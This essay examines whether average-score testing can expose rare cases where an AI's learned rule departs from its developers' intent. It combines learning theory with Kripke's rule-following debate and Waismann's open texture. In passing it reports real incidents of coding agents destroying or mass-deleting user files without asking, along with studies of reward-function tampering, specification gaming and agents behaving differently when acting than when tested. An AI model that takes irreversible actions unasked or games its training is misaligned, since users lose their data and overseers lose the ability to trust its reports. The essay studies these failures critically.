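# Can Ordinary Evaluation Reveal Where a Learned Concept Departs from Its Specification on Rare Cases?

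## Learned concepts, specifications and ordinary evaluation

Developers usually judge a machine-learning system by running it on a sample of typical cases and counting how often it gets them right. A system can score almost perfectly on such a test and still behave in ways its developers did not intend on a few unusual inputs, some of which may matter a great deal. Whether the test can reveal this depends partly on statistics and partly on what it means to have learned one concept rather than another that agrees with it almost everywhere.

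Suppose an AI assistant manages the files on a company's server. Its developers want it to ask the user's permission before any irreversible action, but in training it has learned a slightly different rule, which is to ask only before deleting something. Suppose also that every deletion on this server is permanent, and that the only other irreversible thing the assistant can do is overwrite the only copy of a file, which it does once in 50,000 actions. The two rules agree on every action except these overwrites, where the developers' rule requires the assistant to ask and it goes ahead without asking.

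The example is simple but realistic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists checking in with the user before important, irreversible actions among the behaviours a developer might train for. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can specify which actions need their permission, though some programmers let the agent decide more by itself to save time. Files can also be lost without any delete command. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a product manager reported in July 2025 that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. The assistant had failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwritten all but one of the files with a series of move commands, which a rule about deleting would have allowed.

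### The basic terms

The assistant's *learned concept* is the rule it actually follows, including on cases it has never encountered. The *specification* is what the developers intend in each case, as far as their intentions settle it. Developers cannot train a system directly on their intentions, so they use a *proxy*, such as labelled examples, a written rule, a test or a reward. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent system that keeps a human in the loop, gives an example. The developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve "always" actions, such as uploading a file. "Never" actions, such as scrolling a page, go ahead without approval. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user should see the action first.

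Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw nearly the same distinction under other names. Their "ideal specification" is what the designers want, their "design specification" is the proxy, and their "revealed specification" is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. The learned concept is a little wider than the revealed specification because it also covers what the system would do on inputs it has not yet received.

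Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning by algorithms, supplies an exact version. A concept, as Servedio (2025) defines it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. Write h for the learned concept and c for the specification, with 1 for "ask" and 0 for "go ahead". The *divergence set* is the set of inputs on which they differ:

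D = { x : h(x) ≠ c(x) }

The error rate is the probability of landing in that set when inputs come from P, the distribution that supplies the test cases:

error(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] = P(D)

For the file assistant, D contains only overwrites of a file's sole copy, and the error rate is 1/50,000, or 0.002%. In learning theory, that counts as success for any reasonable tolerance. A learner must be approximately right with high probability but doesn't need zero error, because, as Servedio explains, ruling out very rare "corner cases" may require exposure to every possible instance.

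On an ordinary computer D would be larger, since many deletions are reversible. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when an AI agent should check with its user, includes a pair of test items on this distinction. The user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. In one version the agent moves a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the thumbnail permanently. Real deletions can also turn out to be reversible. Anthropic's model Claude, while working on the page numbers in a law professor's old lecture notes, deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus, and the professor recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An assistant that asks before every deletion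 will make the minor error of asking some unnecessary questions in situations like these.

### The error rate and the cost of errors

The error rate counts a needless question and a lost file as one error each. To bring in their consequences, let k(x) be the cost of a wrong answer on input x, and average that:

cost(h) = the average, over inputs x from P, of k(x) if h(x) ≠ c(x), and of 0 otherwise

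Suppose a lost file costs the company $20,000 and a needless question costs ten cents of somebody's time. Over 50,000 actions, an assistant that overwrites the only copy of one file costs $20,000. A second assistant also errs once in 50,000 actions, but its error is to ask before harmlessly renaming a file, which costs ten cents. A third asks a needless question once in every hundred actions. Its error rate is 500 times that of the other two, so a ranking by error rate would put it last, even though its errors cost only $50 over 50,000 actions.

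Researchers on cost-sensitive classification have long made this point. *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* (2017) contrasts the ordinary error rate, which penalises all mistakes equally, with an expected cost that can vary from example to example. Counting false alarms and misses separately helps, but it doesn't determine the cost either. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) notes that when costs depend on the example, the same counts of each can give different total costs, depending on which examples the system got wrong. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a driving example that resembles the file assistant case. Mistaking a plastic bag for an obstruction is less serious than missing a pedestrian, so a predictor with an overall error of 0.2 can be preferable to one with 0.1 if it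 does much better on a measure aimed at the serious mistakes.

A practical weakness of the cost-weighted figure is that somebody has to supply k(x). If only a file's owner knows how important it is, the value may be a guess. Even a perfect cost function does not help testers who never encounter an input where k(x) is high.

### What an ordinary test measures

Rudner and Toner describe training as gradually adjusting the numbers that make up a model to reduce an objective function, a formula whose value is high when the model performs badly. In image classification, the objective is in effect to misclassify as few training images as possible, which is a proxy for classifying any image correctly. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some data aside beforehand and run the finished model on this *held-out test set*. A *benchmark* is a shared test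 set on which people can compare different systems. In both cases, the main reported result is normally an average, such as the percentage of items correct. *Ordinary evaluation* means scoring a system's outputs on a finite set of typical inputs and reporting the average. It is a *black-box* method because the testers look only at inputs and outputs. A *white-box* method also examines the model's internal workings.

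Using average test performance to predict performance in use assumes, among other things, that the test cases resemble the later ones. In the standard theory, training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Servedio compares a learner outside that setting to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

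The scores also have to be correct, which is hard to ensure for questions of permission. The three computer-science students who labelled the 156 scenarios in DelegationBench were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on seven. Automatic scoring was also a problem when Pochampally had models carry out tasks with simulated tools. A rule that required every argument of a tool call to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls, while two human reviewers estimated from a sample that 94% and 96% of calls did what they were meant to do.

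Finally, the system has to behave the same way in testing and in use. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what to do, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out. Every model checked with the user less often when acting, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% of scenarios to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways at once, so the cause is unclear, but the score from one did not carry over to the other. *SEAM* (2026) hints at one mechanism. It replayed the runs of computer-using agents up to the final confirmation page of a harmful task, then asked each agent whether to submit or stop. Agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of the tasks when the fact that revealed the harm was on that page, but in 2–14% when they had read it in an email several steps earlier, although agents that saw all the pages together could form the right judgement.

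The file assistant's expected score is still 99.998% when all of these assumptions hold, that is, when the test actions come from the same server, an expert marks every answer, and the assistant behaves in the test as it does at work. A test of a thousand typical actions will most likely contain no overwrite of an only copy, in which case the assistant scores 100%.

A crude rule can also do respectably on a test full of relevant cases. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that signal a missing fact, otherwise asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But the benchmark also contains 48 matched pairs of scenarios that differ in one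 feature, such as whether the action is reversible. The rule changed its decision in nine of these pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46–71%. The rule is a deliberate counterexample, so it is little evidence of how models decide, but it shows that a concept can score well on average while ignoring most of the features that matter under the specification.

### Three failures that look alike

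Suppose the assistant has now overwritten the only copy of an important file. An outside observer can tell only that it didn't ask first, which could have happened for different reasons.

The proxy may have been wrong. Perhaps the people who labelled the training examples marked overwriting as harmless, or a table of action types listed "save file" as never irreversible, and the assistant learned what the developers taught it. *Specification gaming* is a problem of this kind, in which the system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the specification. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", where the "literal specification" is what we call the proxy. Sometimes a failed test exposes a bad proxy. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which tests neural networks against written requirements,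 found driving images on which a network had failed a requirement about red lights. The light controlled the car's lane but was far down the road. The paper suggests that a developer might amend the requirement, for instance by adding "within 25 meters".

Alternatively, the proxy was right and the assistant learned something else. Every label was correct, but no training example involved overwriting an only copy, so the intended rule and the learned one both fitted the data. This is a case of *underspecification*, in which many different predictors fit the training and test data equally well. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after training in which that goal matched the intended one. The two kinds of failure can combine. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that had opportunities for minor gaming during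 training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, later occasionally tampered with their own reward function.

Developers can sometimes reduce this problem by writing the rule down. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models that Pochampally tested chose between acting and asking with 97–100% accuracy. A written policy would help the file assistant only if the assistant also recognised an overwrite as irreversible.

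The specification may also have no answer. Suppose the company keeps old backup tapes from which a specialist could probably recover the file in two weeks. If the developers never decided whether such a loss counts as irreversible, c(x) has no value, and the assistant's choice is neither right nor wrong by the specification as it stands.

Repeating the same test will not separate these explanations. Somebody has to apply the labelling rule to the case by hand and ask the developers what they intended. If the rule gives "go ahead" and the developers intended "ask", the labels need repair. If both answers are "ask", the problem is what the system learned from its training. If the developers cannot say what they intended, they need to decide what the system should do before anyone can call its behaviour a bug.

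### Rare, critical and out-of-distribution

A *rare case* is an input with low probability under the distribution that the tests are drawn from. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a face detector given an image of a watermelon, which is oval like a face and has something that looks like eyes. In the paper's model, the training set contains many typical examples and a few rare ones, and a classifier that does well on the typical examples may err on most of the rare ones.

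An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the training data. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) notes that the term has several definitions, adopts a strict one, and tests image classifiers on microscopy images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is a class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled images used to train the classifiers. The watermelon is rare but in-distribution, whereas rangoli is out of distribution for these classifiers but would be common in an app that sorts photographs of Indian festivals.

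A *critical case* is one in which a wrong answer would be very damaging, whether the case is common or rare. Mass deletion is critical even for an assistant that handles it every week, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash carried one out on instruction without warning the user or asking for confirmation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for measuring damage against the value people would have had with no agent at all, rather than against the best possible outcome, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. An agent does harm when it leaves people below that baseline, and the degree of harm depends on how far it undoes the benefits already in place, so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. By this measure, a needless question usually just makes the file assistant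 less useful, while one lost file may leave the company worse off than if it had never installed the assistant.

The overwrite in the example is rare and critical, and it is in-distribution because it comes from the same server as everything else the assistant does. Its rarity depends on that server's workload. If the same assistant merges two archives in which thousands of files share names, it may repeatedly overwrite files that have no other copy.

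## Meaning as potential: what a concept says about cases never met

The file assistant may work for months before a task involves overwriting a file that has no other copy. Until then, "ask before deleting" and "ask before anything irreversible" require the same behaviour, yet the example assumes that the assistant already follows the rule about deleting. Its past behaviour can't make that true, because it fits both rules. The natural explanation is that it is true because of what the assistant would do if such an overwrite came up. On this view, a concept is a kind of potential, and its meaning lies in what holds in possible cases as well as actual ones. The view has a long history in philosophy, and since 1982 it has had a famous sceptical argument to answer.

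### Would-bes and dispositions

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came to this view after changing his mind. In 1878 he proposed that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects, so calling something hard means, among other things, that most materials will not scratch it. He wrote that if a diamond perished before anyone could test it, it would not be false to call it soft, because hard and soft things do not differ until they are tested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* recounts that he rejected this conclusion about twenty years later. He now held that the diamond was hard, because most materials would have failed to scratch it if anyone had tried. Peirce had moved from indicative conditionals ("if you rub it, this will happen") to subjunctive ones ("if you were to rub it, this would happen"), which can be true of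 a stone that nobody ever rubs.

Peirce called such facts "would-bes" and took them to be real features of the world rather than reports of what people know. Alston (1955), in *Pragmatism and the Verifiability Theory of Meaning*, quotes a late formulation on which the total meaning of applying a concept to a thing lies in how the thing would behave under all conceivable circumstances of a given kind. No number of actual events can cover all those circumstances, since even an endless record of throws of a die leaves out the throws that nobody made. Peirce remarks in a footnote to *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (reprinted in 1978) that an endless series of acts is not a habit or a would-be, though it is a first step towards one.

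Rudolf Carnap, one of the logical empiricists, ran into the untested diamond from another direction, while trying to connect the vocabulary of science to observation. Anthony, in *Dispositions and modals*, traces the philosophical literature on dispositions to Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* (1937), the first part of which had appeared in 1936. Words such as "soluble" describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions. Suppose we define "x is soluble" as "whenever x is in water, x dissolves". In standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would count as soluble. Carnap therefore gave up on a full definition and used what he called a reduction sentence:

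if x is put in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves

This settles whether the word applies to each thing that is put into water, but it leaves open whether the word applies to the match until another sentence covers that case, such as one about other pieces of the same wood.

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), Carnap applied the idea to words. A word's *extension* is the set of things it is true of, and its *intension* is, roughly, its meaning. Carnap held that a word's intension for a given speaker is the general condition a thing must satisfy for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. "Unicorn" and "goblin" have the same extension, since neither exists, so a linguist who recorded only how people describe real things could never distinguish their meanings. The linguist has to describe imaginary creatures and ask which word the speaker would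 apply to them. Carnap thought the same notion would apply to a robot, and he pointed out that someone who knew the robot's structure might work out its intensions from that, without running trials.

An assistant's learned concept depends on what it is disposed to do, and a disposition in this sense differs from an ability. McGinn's *Potentiality* gives the example of a person who has the potential to be a concert pianist but is disposed to become an alcoholic. An assistant could likewise be able to recognise that an overwrite is irreversible and still be disposed to go ahead.

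### Grue and quus

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green before some future time t and blue thereafter. All the emeralds examined so far fit "emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "emeralds are green", although the two generalisations imply different colours for every emerald that survives past t. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so would the definition of "green" for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before t and green thereafter. That speaker would define "green" as grue before t and bleen thereafter, and could reject it for the same reason we might reject "grue".

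Goodman wanted to know which generalisations our evidence supports. Saul Kripke used a similar trick to ask what a speaker means, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The book expounds an argument that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and he does not actually endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. He defines a function called quus:

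x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Now take someone called Jones who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant quus, so that if she wants to go on using the sign as before, she should answer 5. The argument goes like this:

1. Jones has done only finitely many sums.
2. Every one of them fits quus as well as it fits plus.
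3. If she meant plus, some fact about her made it so, and that fact settles which answers are correct for sums she has never done.
4. No fact about her behaviour or her mind does this.
5. So there is no fact that she meant plus.

In the notation introduced earlier, the divergence set of plus and quus consists of all pairs with at least one number of 57 or more, and every sum Jones has done lies outside it. The number 57 is arbitrary, because whatever sums she has done, the sceptic can define a version of quus that starts to differ from plus just beyond them. And if there was no fact about what she meant in the past, there is none about what she means now, by "+" or by any other word.

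The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Kripke defends by going through the candidate facts. Perhaps Jones learned a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps, put them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant some deviant operation that matches counting only for small heaps. Perhaps adding comes with a special feeling or a mental picture, but a feeling does not determine that the answer is 125, and a picture can also be interpreted in deviant ways. The plus hypothesis is simpler, but simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one.

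Finally, meaning plus may be a basic state that nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke calls this desperate. Several philosophers have still adopted some version of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports their complaint that the sceptic assumes facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. They may be right. But their answer would do little to help someone testing a machine, because it does not identify anything else the tester could measure.

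### The dispositional answer

A more promising fact is that Jones was disposed to answer 125 all along. *Semantic dispositionalism* is the view that a speaker's dispositions to use a word determine what it refers to. On this view, Jones meant plus before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Kripke has three objections to this view.

One problem is that Jones's dispositions are finite. There are infinitely many sums, and most involve numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with plus on every sum Jones could manage and differ on the rest.

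Error is another problem for the view that dispositions determine meaning. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

Kripke's deepest objection, which concerns normativity, is that a dispositional account describes what Jones would answer, when her meaning plus has to do with what she should answer. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is, and many deny that meaning imposes obligations on anyone. But hardly anyone denies that if Jones means plus, 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is incorrect. A dispositional account has to allow for at least that.

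Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude objection by arguing that ordinary objects also have dispositions they could never display. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it arrived. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass at Alpha Centauri without changing its physical make-up, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers of any length. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she actually has the potential to be world champion.

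Blackburn and others also suggested looking at the steps of a calculation instead of its result. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, describes Neil Tennant and Jon Cogburn's version, in which a person need only be able to handle any given stretch of a sum, such as adding 7 and 5 and carrying the 1. Podlaskowski found two gaps. First, adding also requires taking the columns in the right order, which a person with a limited memory and lifespan cannot keep up over a trillion columns. Second, some tasks do not break into small pieces. Joining two sentences with "and" in a logical proof requires handling the whole of each sentence, however long it is. His own remedy is a model of the person that leaves out the traits that limit her but gives her no new powers.

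Jared Warren's 2020 reply to Kripke is the most developed attempt along these lines. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) sets out its parts. For small numbers, Jones has a *simple* disposition to give the sum immediately. For 1,091 + 2,906, she has a *complex* disposition to work through the columns and arrive at 3,997. For numbers too long to finish, she has neither. But for each column, she is disposed to add the two digits and any carried 1, write down the last digit and carry what remains. Linked together, these steps produce the sum. Warren calls this a *composite* disposition, and Jones can have it even though she would die before finishing. Guardo thinks this part of the reply looks promising. Podlaskowski's worry about order still seems to apply, since the composite disposition yields the sum only if the steps are linked in the right way.

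To deal with error, Warren restricts which dispositions count. The situation must be *normal*, meaning that nothing inside or outside Jones, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition must be *general*, meaning that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It must also be *stable*, meaning that the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she repeats the same sum. Jones means plus if her general and stable dispositions in normal situations match addition, so an occasional slip counts as a mistake.

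Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (*Synthese*), argues against these conditions with a new variant of quus. If Jones's attempts at 68 + 57 are numbered in order, *temporal quaddition* requires the answer 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on all the others. If Jones says 125 every time, her answers depart from temporal quaddition only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but only about 7.8% of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Jones's answers are therefore stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Warren could exclude temporal quaddition by demanding a perfect match, but he can't do so consistently, because he allows that some errors will occur even in normal situations. The file assistant's problem has the same structure, because two rules that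 disagree on a vanishing fraction of cases both satisfy a condition about proportions.

In one of Berg's more ordinary examples, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may call both "elms", even when sober and in daylight. On Warren's account, that person's word "elm" means *elm or beech*, so the person makes no mistake. Yet the same person may insist that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. Berg concludes that Warren has misread the problem of error. Warren looks for conditions that eliminate mistakes, but he needs to explain what makes a use of a word a mistake rather than a correct use of some other concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point against Warren's appeal to normal situations. Infinitely many functions differ from addition somewhere, and it is hard to see how a description that mentions only sobriety, clean air and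 the like could rule out all of them as what Jones means.

Guardo raises another difficulty, which would remain even if Warren's conditions picked out all the right answers. Jones has different dispositions when she is sober than when she is drunk, and the account must explain why the sober ones fix what she means. It would be circular to say that the sober ones give correct answers, since the account was supposed to explain correctness. Guardo compares this demand to one that brain scientists routinely meet. If they identify the storage of general knowledge with certain facts about the cortex, they must explain what is special about those facts.

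These objections do not refute every form of dispositionalism. The elm example depends on considering one habit in isolation, and Henry Jackman has argued that a holistic version, on which all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what she means, can survive Kripke's objections. The person who mixes up the trees is presumably also disposed to accept a botanist's correction. Berg replies that this kind of move takes the standard of correctness from outside the speaker, so someone must still explain where the botanists' standard comes from.

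The objections also apply much less to the learned concept in the file assistant example than to the specification. The learned concept is by definition the way the system actually treats cases, so a dispositional account suits it well. The objection from finitude has little force, because a language model accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though astronomically large. The objection from error has little force either, because the assistant acts in line with its learned concept when it overwrites the file, and the overwrite is a mistake only by the standard of the specification. If the system chooses its outputs partly at random, its disposition is a probability, like that of Peirce's die. Guardo's question about privilege still matters in practice, because a model may treat the same case differently when it acts and when it only answers questions,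 as Pochampally found. Neither response has to be chosen as the real concept, but anyone who describes a learned concept has to say which conditions the description covers.

The specification, by contrast, can't just be the developers' dispositions to label examples. If it were, a developer disposed to mark "save file" as harmless late on a Friday would be right to do so, and no label could ever be wrong. Kripke makes a similar point about machines. A real calculator has a limited display and parts that can jam, so we can't simply say that it embodies addition. To say that it has malfunctioned, rather than correctly computed some odd function, we have to appeal to what its designer intended, and the sceptic's question then applies to the designer.

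### Natural properties and the community

David Lewis accepted the naive response to Kripke, that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big and to quadd is to do something different. In a 1983 paper he tried to justify this with a theory of *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Adding is less natural, and quadding is even less so because its definition needs an extra "or". On his theory, when a speaker's use of a word fits several candidates, the word refers to the most natural of them, so "green" means green and "+" means plus.

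Boghossian objects that it is not obvious the theory applies to the example it was meant for. Naturalness was supposed to explain why things resemble one another and why some regularities are laws, and he sees no single notion that covers both natural properties in that sense and natural mathematical functions. Jones also knows that 125 accords with what she means without comparing the naturalness of rival hypotheses, and it is unclear how she could know this if naturalness determines what she means. James Shaw has recently defended a more modest version, in which we mean whatever continues our clearly good uses in the most regular and uniform way, in the everyday sense of "regular" and "uniform".

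Even a successful theory of naturalness would do little for the file assistant. Naturalness counts against rivals such as quus, which Kripke calls wild, but "ask before deleting" is a short, sensible rule that many people follow. It is arguably simpler than "ask before anything irreversible", which requires judging what the company could recover. Lewis's principle also breaks ties only between candidates that fit a speaker's use and dispositions equally well, and the assistant's dispositions already distinguish the two rules, since it would go ahead with the overwrite.

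Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about Jones alone. On this view, we are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases, and her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because it helps us tell a grocer who will count out five apples as we would from one with quus-like inclinations. It also gives a clear standard by which an individual can be wrong. Developers treat labels in roughly the same way when they take a majority vote among annotators.

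A whole community can be wrong. Boghossian's example involves cows that look like horses. If everyone would call such an animal a horse on a dark night, agreement would make that answer correct, even though the animal is a cow. The sceptic can also ask the original question about the community. It too has done only finitely many sums, so what makes its standard for "+" plus rather than some quus that diverges where no one has ever calculated? If the answer is what its members would say, the objections to dispositionalism return. A majority label has both weaknesses, since annotators may share a blind spot about overwriting and their votes cover only the examples they were shown.

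### What fixes the answer and how a tester could know it

Kripke's sceptic allows Jones to remember everything Jones has done and know every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour, and argues that Jones still could not find the fact that makes plus the concept she has. Because the argument doesn't depend on a lack of evidence, Boghossian and many others read it as *metaphysical*, concerning what, if anything, makes one concept rather than another the one that Jones has. Hannah Ginsborg is among those who defend an *epistemological* reading, on which it concerns knowledge or justification. Whichever reading of Kripke is right, a tester has an epistemic question to answer and, unlike the idealised Jones, must answer it from limited observations.

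Suppose that the dispositionalist is right, at least about machines. The assistant has handled 40,000 actions without meeting a file that has no other copy, but its software and trained parameters already determine that it would overwrite such a file without asking. The untested case therefore has a fact about it, just as Peirce's diamond had a fact about its hardness. This answers the metaphysical question about the learned concept, but it doesn't help a tester who holds the log of those actions find out what the assistant would do.

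The reason is easy to state exactly. Let T be the set of inputs in the test, and let h₁ and h₂ be two possible learned concepts that agree on everything in T but differ on some input x* outside it:

h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every x in T, but h₁(x*) ≠ h₂(x*)

Whatever the method of scoring, any score computed only from the system's outputs on T must be the same for h₁ and h₂, even though h₁(x*) and h₂(x*) are both definite.

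This argument needs all of its assumptions. If the tester has good reason to rule out enough candidate rules in advance that no two of the rest agree throughout T, the test can settle which one the system has learned. If the tester may look inside the system, outputs are not the only evidence, which was Carnap's point about the robot. And a tester who thinks of x* can always add it to the test, which takes only a few minutes: create a file with no other copy, tell the assistant to save over it and see what happens. Ordinary tests miss the overwrite because it is rare and nobody looked for it, so scepticism about meaning is a poor explanation of why they miss it.

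Conversely, a tester might learn to predict every output the assistant will ever give and still need the specification to know which ones are errors.

### Rule-following and machine learning

Some philosophers have drawn practical advice for machine learning from this debate. Following Wittgenstein more than Kripke, they argue that a rule never fully determines its own application, even in mathematics. People mostly apply rules the same way because they have similar training and share a psychology, a social group and a culture. Machines lack that background, so clearer instructions and longer lists of exceptions will always leave gaps. The philosophers advise showing a system how different people carry out a command in many contexts, and having trainers mark the system's own attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory without explaining why. Developers might also build different systems for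 different groups of users.

The diagnosis is plausible for people and gives a reason to distrust a written rule that comes without examples, but it does not show that the remedy works. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment on a trained system. The support it cites for building several systems comes from research on human programmers' mistakes. More importantly, demonstrations are finite too. If an assistant watches ten thousand people of every background ask before they delete files, and none of them ever overwrites an only copy, the demonstrations still fit both rules equally well. People with the same training may still agree about the next case because they also share a biology and a way of life. We would need evidence that a neural network given the same examples will extend them as people do.

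The philosophers who give this advice concede that it may not settle how to apply a rule in an unforeseen situation. They also hold that there is then no standard by which a response could be wrong. That claim is too strong for the overwrite. The developers may never have thought about overwriting, but they meant the assistant to ask before irreversible actions, and overwriting the only copy of a file is plainly irreversible, just as 68 + 57 is plainly a sum although Jones had never done it. The old backup tapes are a better example for the philosophers' claim, because the developers' intention may not determine an answer there.

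## Cases the specification does not settle

An assistant can diverge from its specification only where the specification settles the case. It may not settle whether the assistant is allowed to overwrite a file that a specialist could recover from old backup tapes in two weeks. A tester who marks the assistant wrong for overwriting such a file is making a decision that belongs to the developers.

To allow for this, treat the specification c as a partial function, which means that it has no value for some inputs. Call the set of those inputs U. The divergence set then contains only settled cases:

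D = { x : x is not in U, and h(x) ≠ c(x) }

Suppose a test of 1,000 actions includes ten that the specification doesn't settle, and the assistant gets three of the other 990 wrong. If the annotators have to label everything, the reported error rate for the same behaviour could be anything from 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on how they happen to label the ten.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. In one of his examples, you say there is a cat next door, go to look, and find one that purrs when you pat it. Later the creature grows gigantic, or it dies and comes back to life. People's past use of the word "cat" does not settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, because nobody has had to use the word for anything like this.

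Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give an exact formulation. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that

- nothing about the established use of P, and nothing about the non-linguistic facts, determines that P holds of a, and
- nothing determines that P fails to hold of a.

Since the object only has to be possible, a word can have open texture even if every case anyone has met is clear. Sometimes an unclear case does arise, as with the word "mother", an example Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus, and usually that she raised the child. When technology separated these roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother. Speakers can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several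 senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

Waismann thought that most empirical concepts were like this, including gold. He asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now reply, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of our samples, so scientists would discover whether the substance was gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for different purposes, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the reply works for gold, it is hard to see how it could work for "irreversible", because the developers' use of that word depends on what the company would accept as getting a file back, which no science studies.

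Shapiro (2025) thinks Waismann was not quite right to suggest that mathematical concepts are closed, meaning that they settle every case. Concepts in arithmetic do seem more likely than others to be closed.

### Vagueness and ignorance

Open texture is easy to confuse with vagueness. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* sets out the standard illustration of vagueness, the heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet one grain is not a heap. "Irreversible" is vague in the same way. The loss of a file is reversible if the company can restore the file in a second and irreversible if restoring it would take a thousand years, yet no single extra second seems to make the difference.

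This sort of vagueness can be remedied by agreeing on a threshold. In Shapiro and Roberts' example, people agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. Similarly, the developers can agree that a loss is irreversible if recovery would take more than three working days, which settles the case of the backup tapes. Waismann argued that open texture has no such remedy, because nobody can predict what will raise the next doubt. Suppose the assistant overwrites the only copy of a contract, and an hour later a language model uses old emails to reconstruct a text that both parties accept as their contract. The three-day limit doesn't settle whether the company has recovered its file. The developers could add a clause about reconstructions, but some other strange case could still turn up later.

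Ignorance of the facts is a different problem. If an employee may have a copy of the file on a laptop at home, the question of whether the loss is permanent has an answer, and somebody should check the laptop. Imocrante and Zanetti, in *Why Open Texture?*, call a thing *definitely* an F if speakers' thoughts and practices determine conditions for applying "F" and the facts determine that the thing meets them. In the laptop case we are unsure of the facts, whereas in the case of the reconstructed contract we know all the facts but lack a condition to apply to them.

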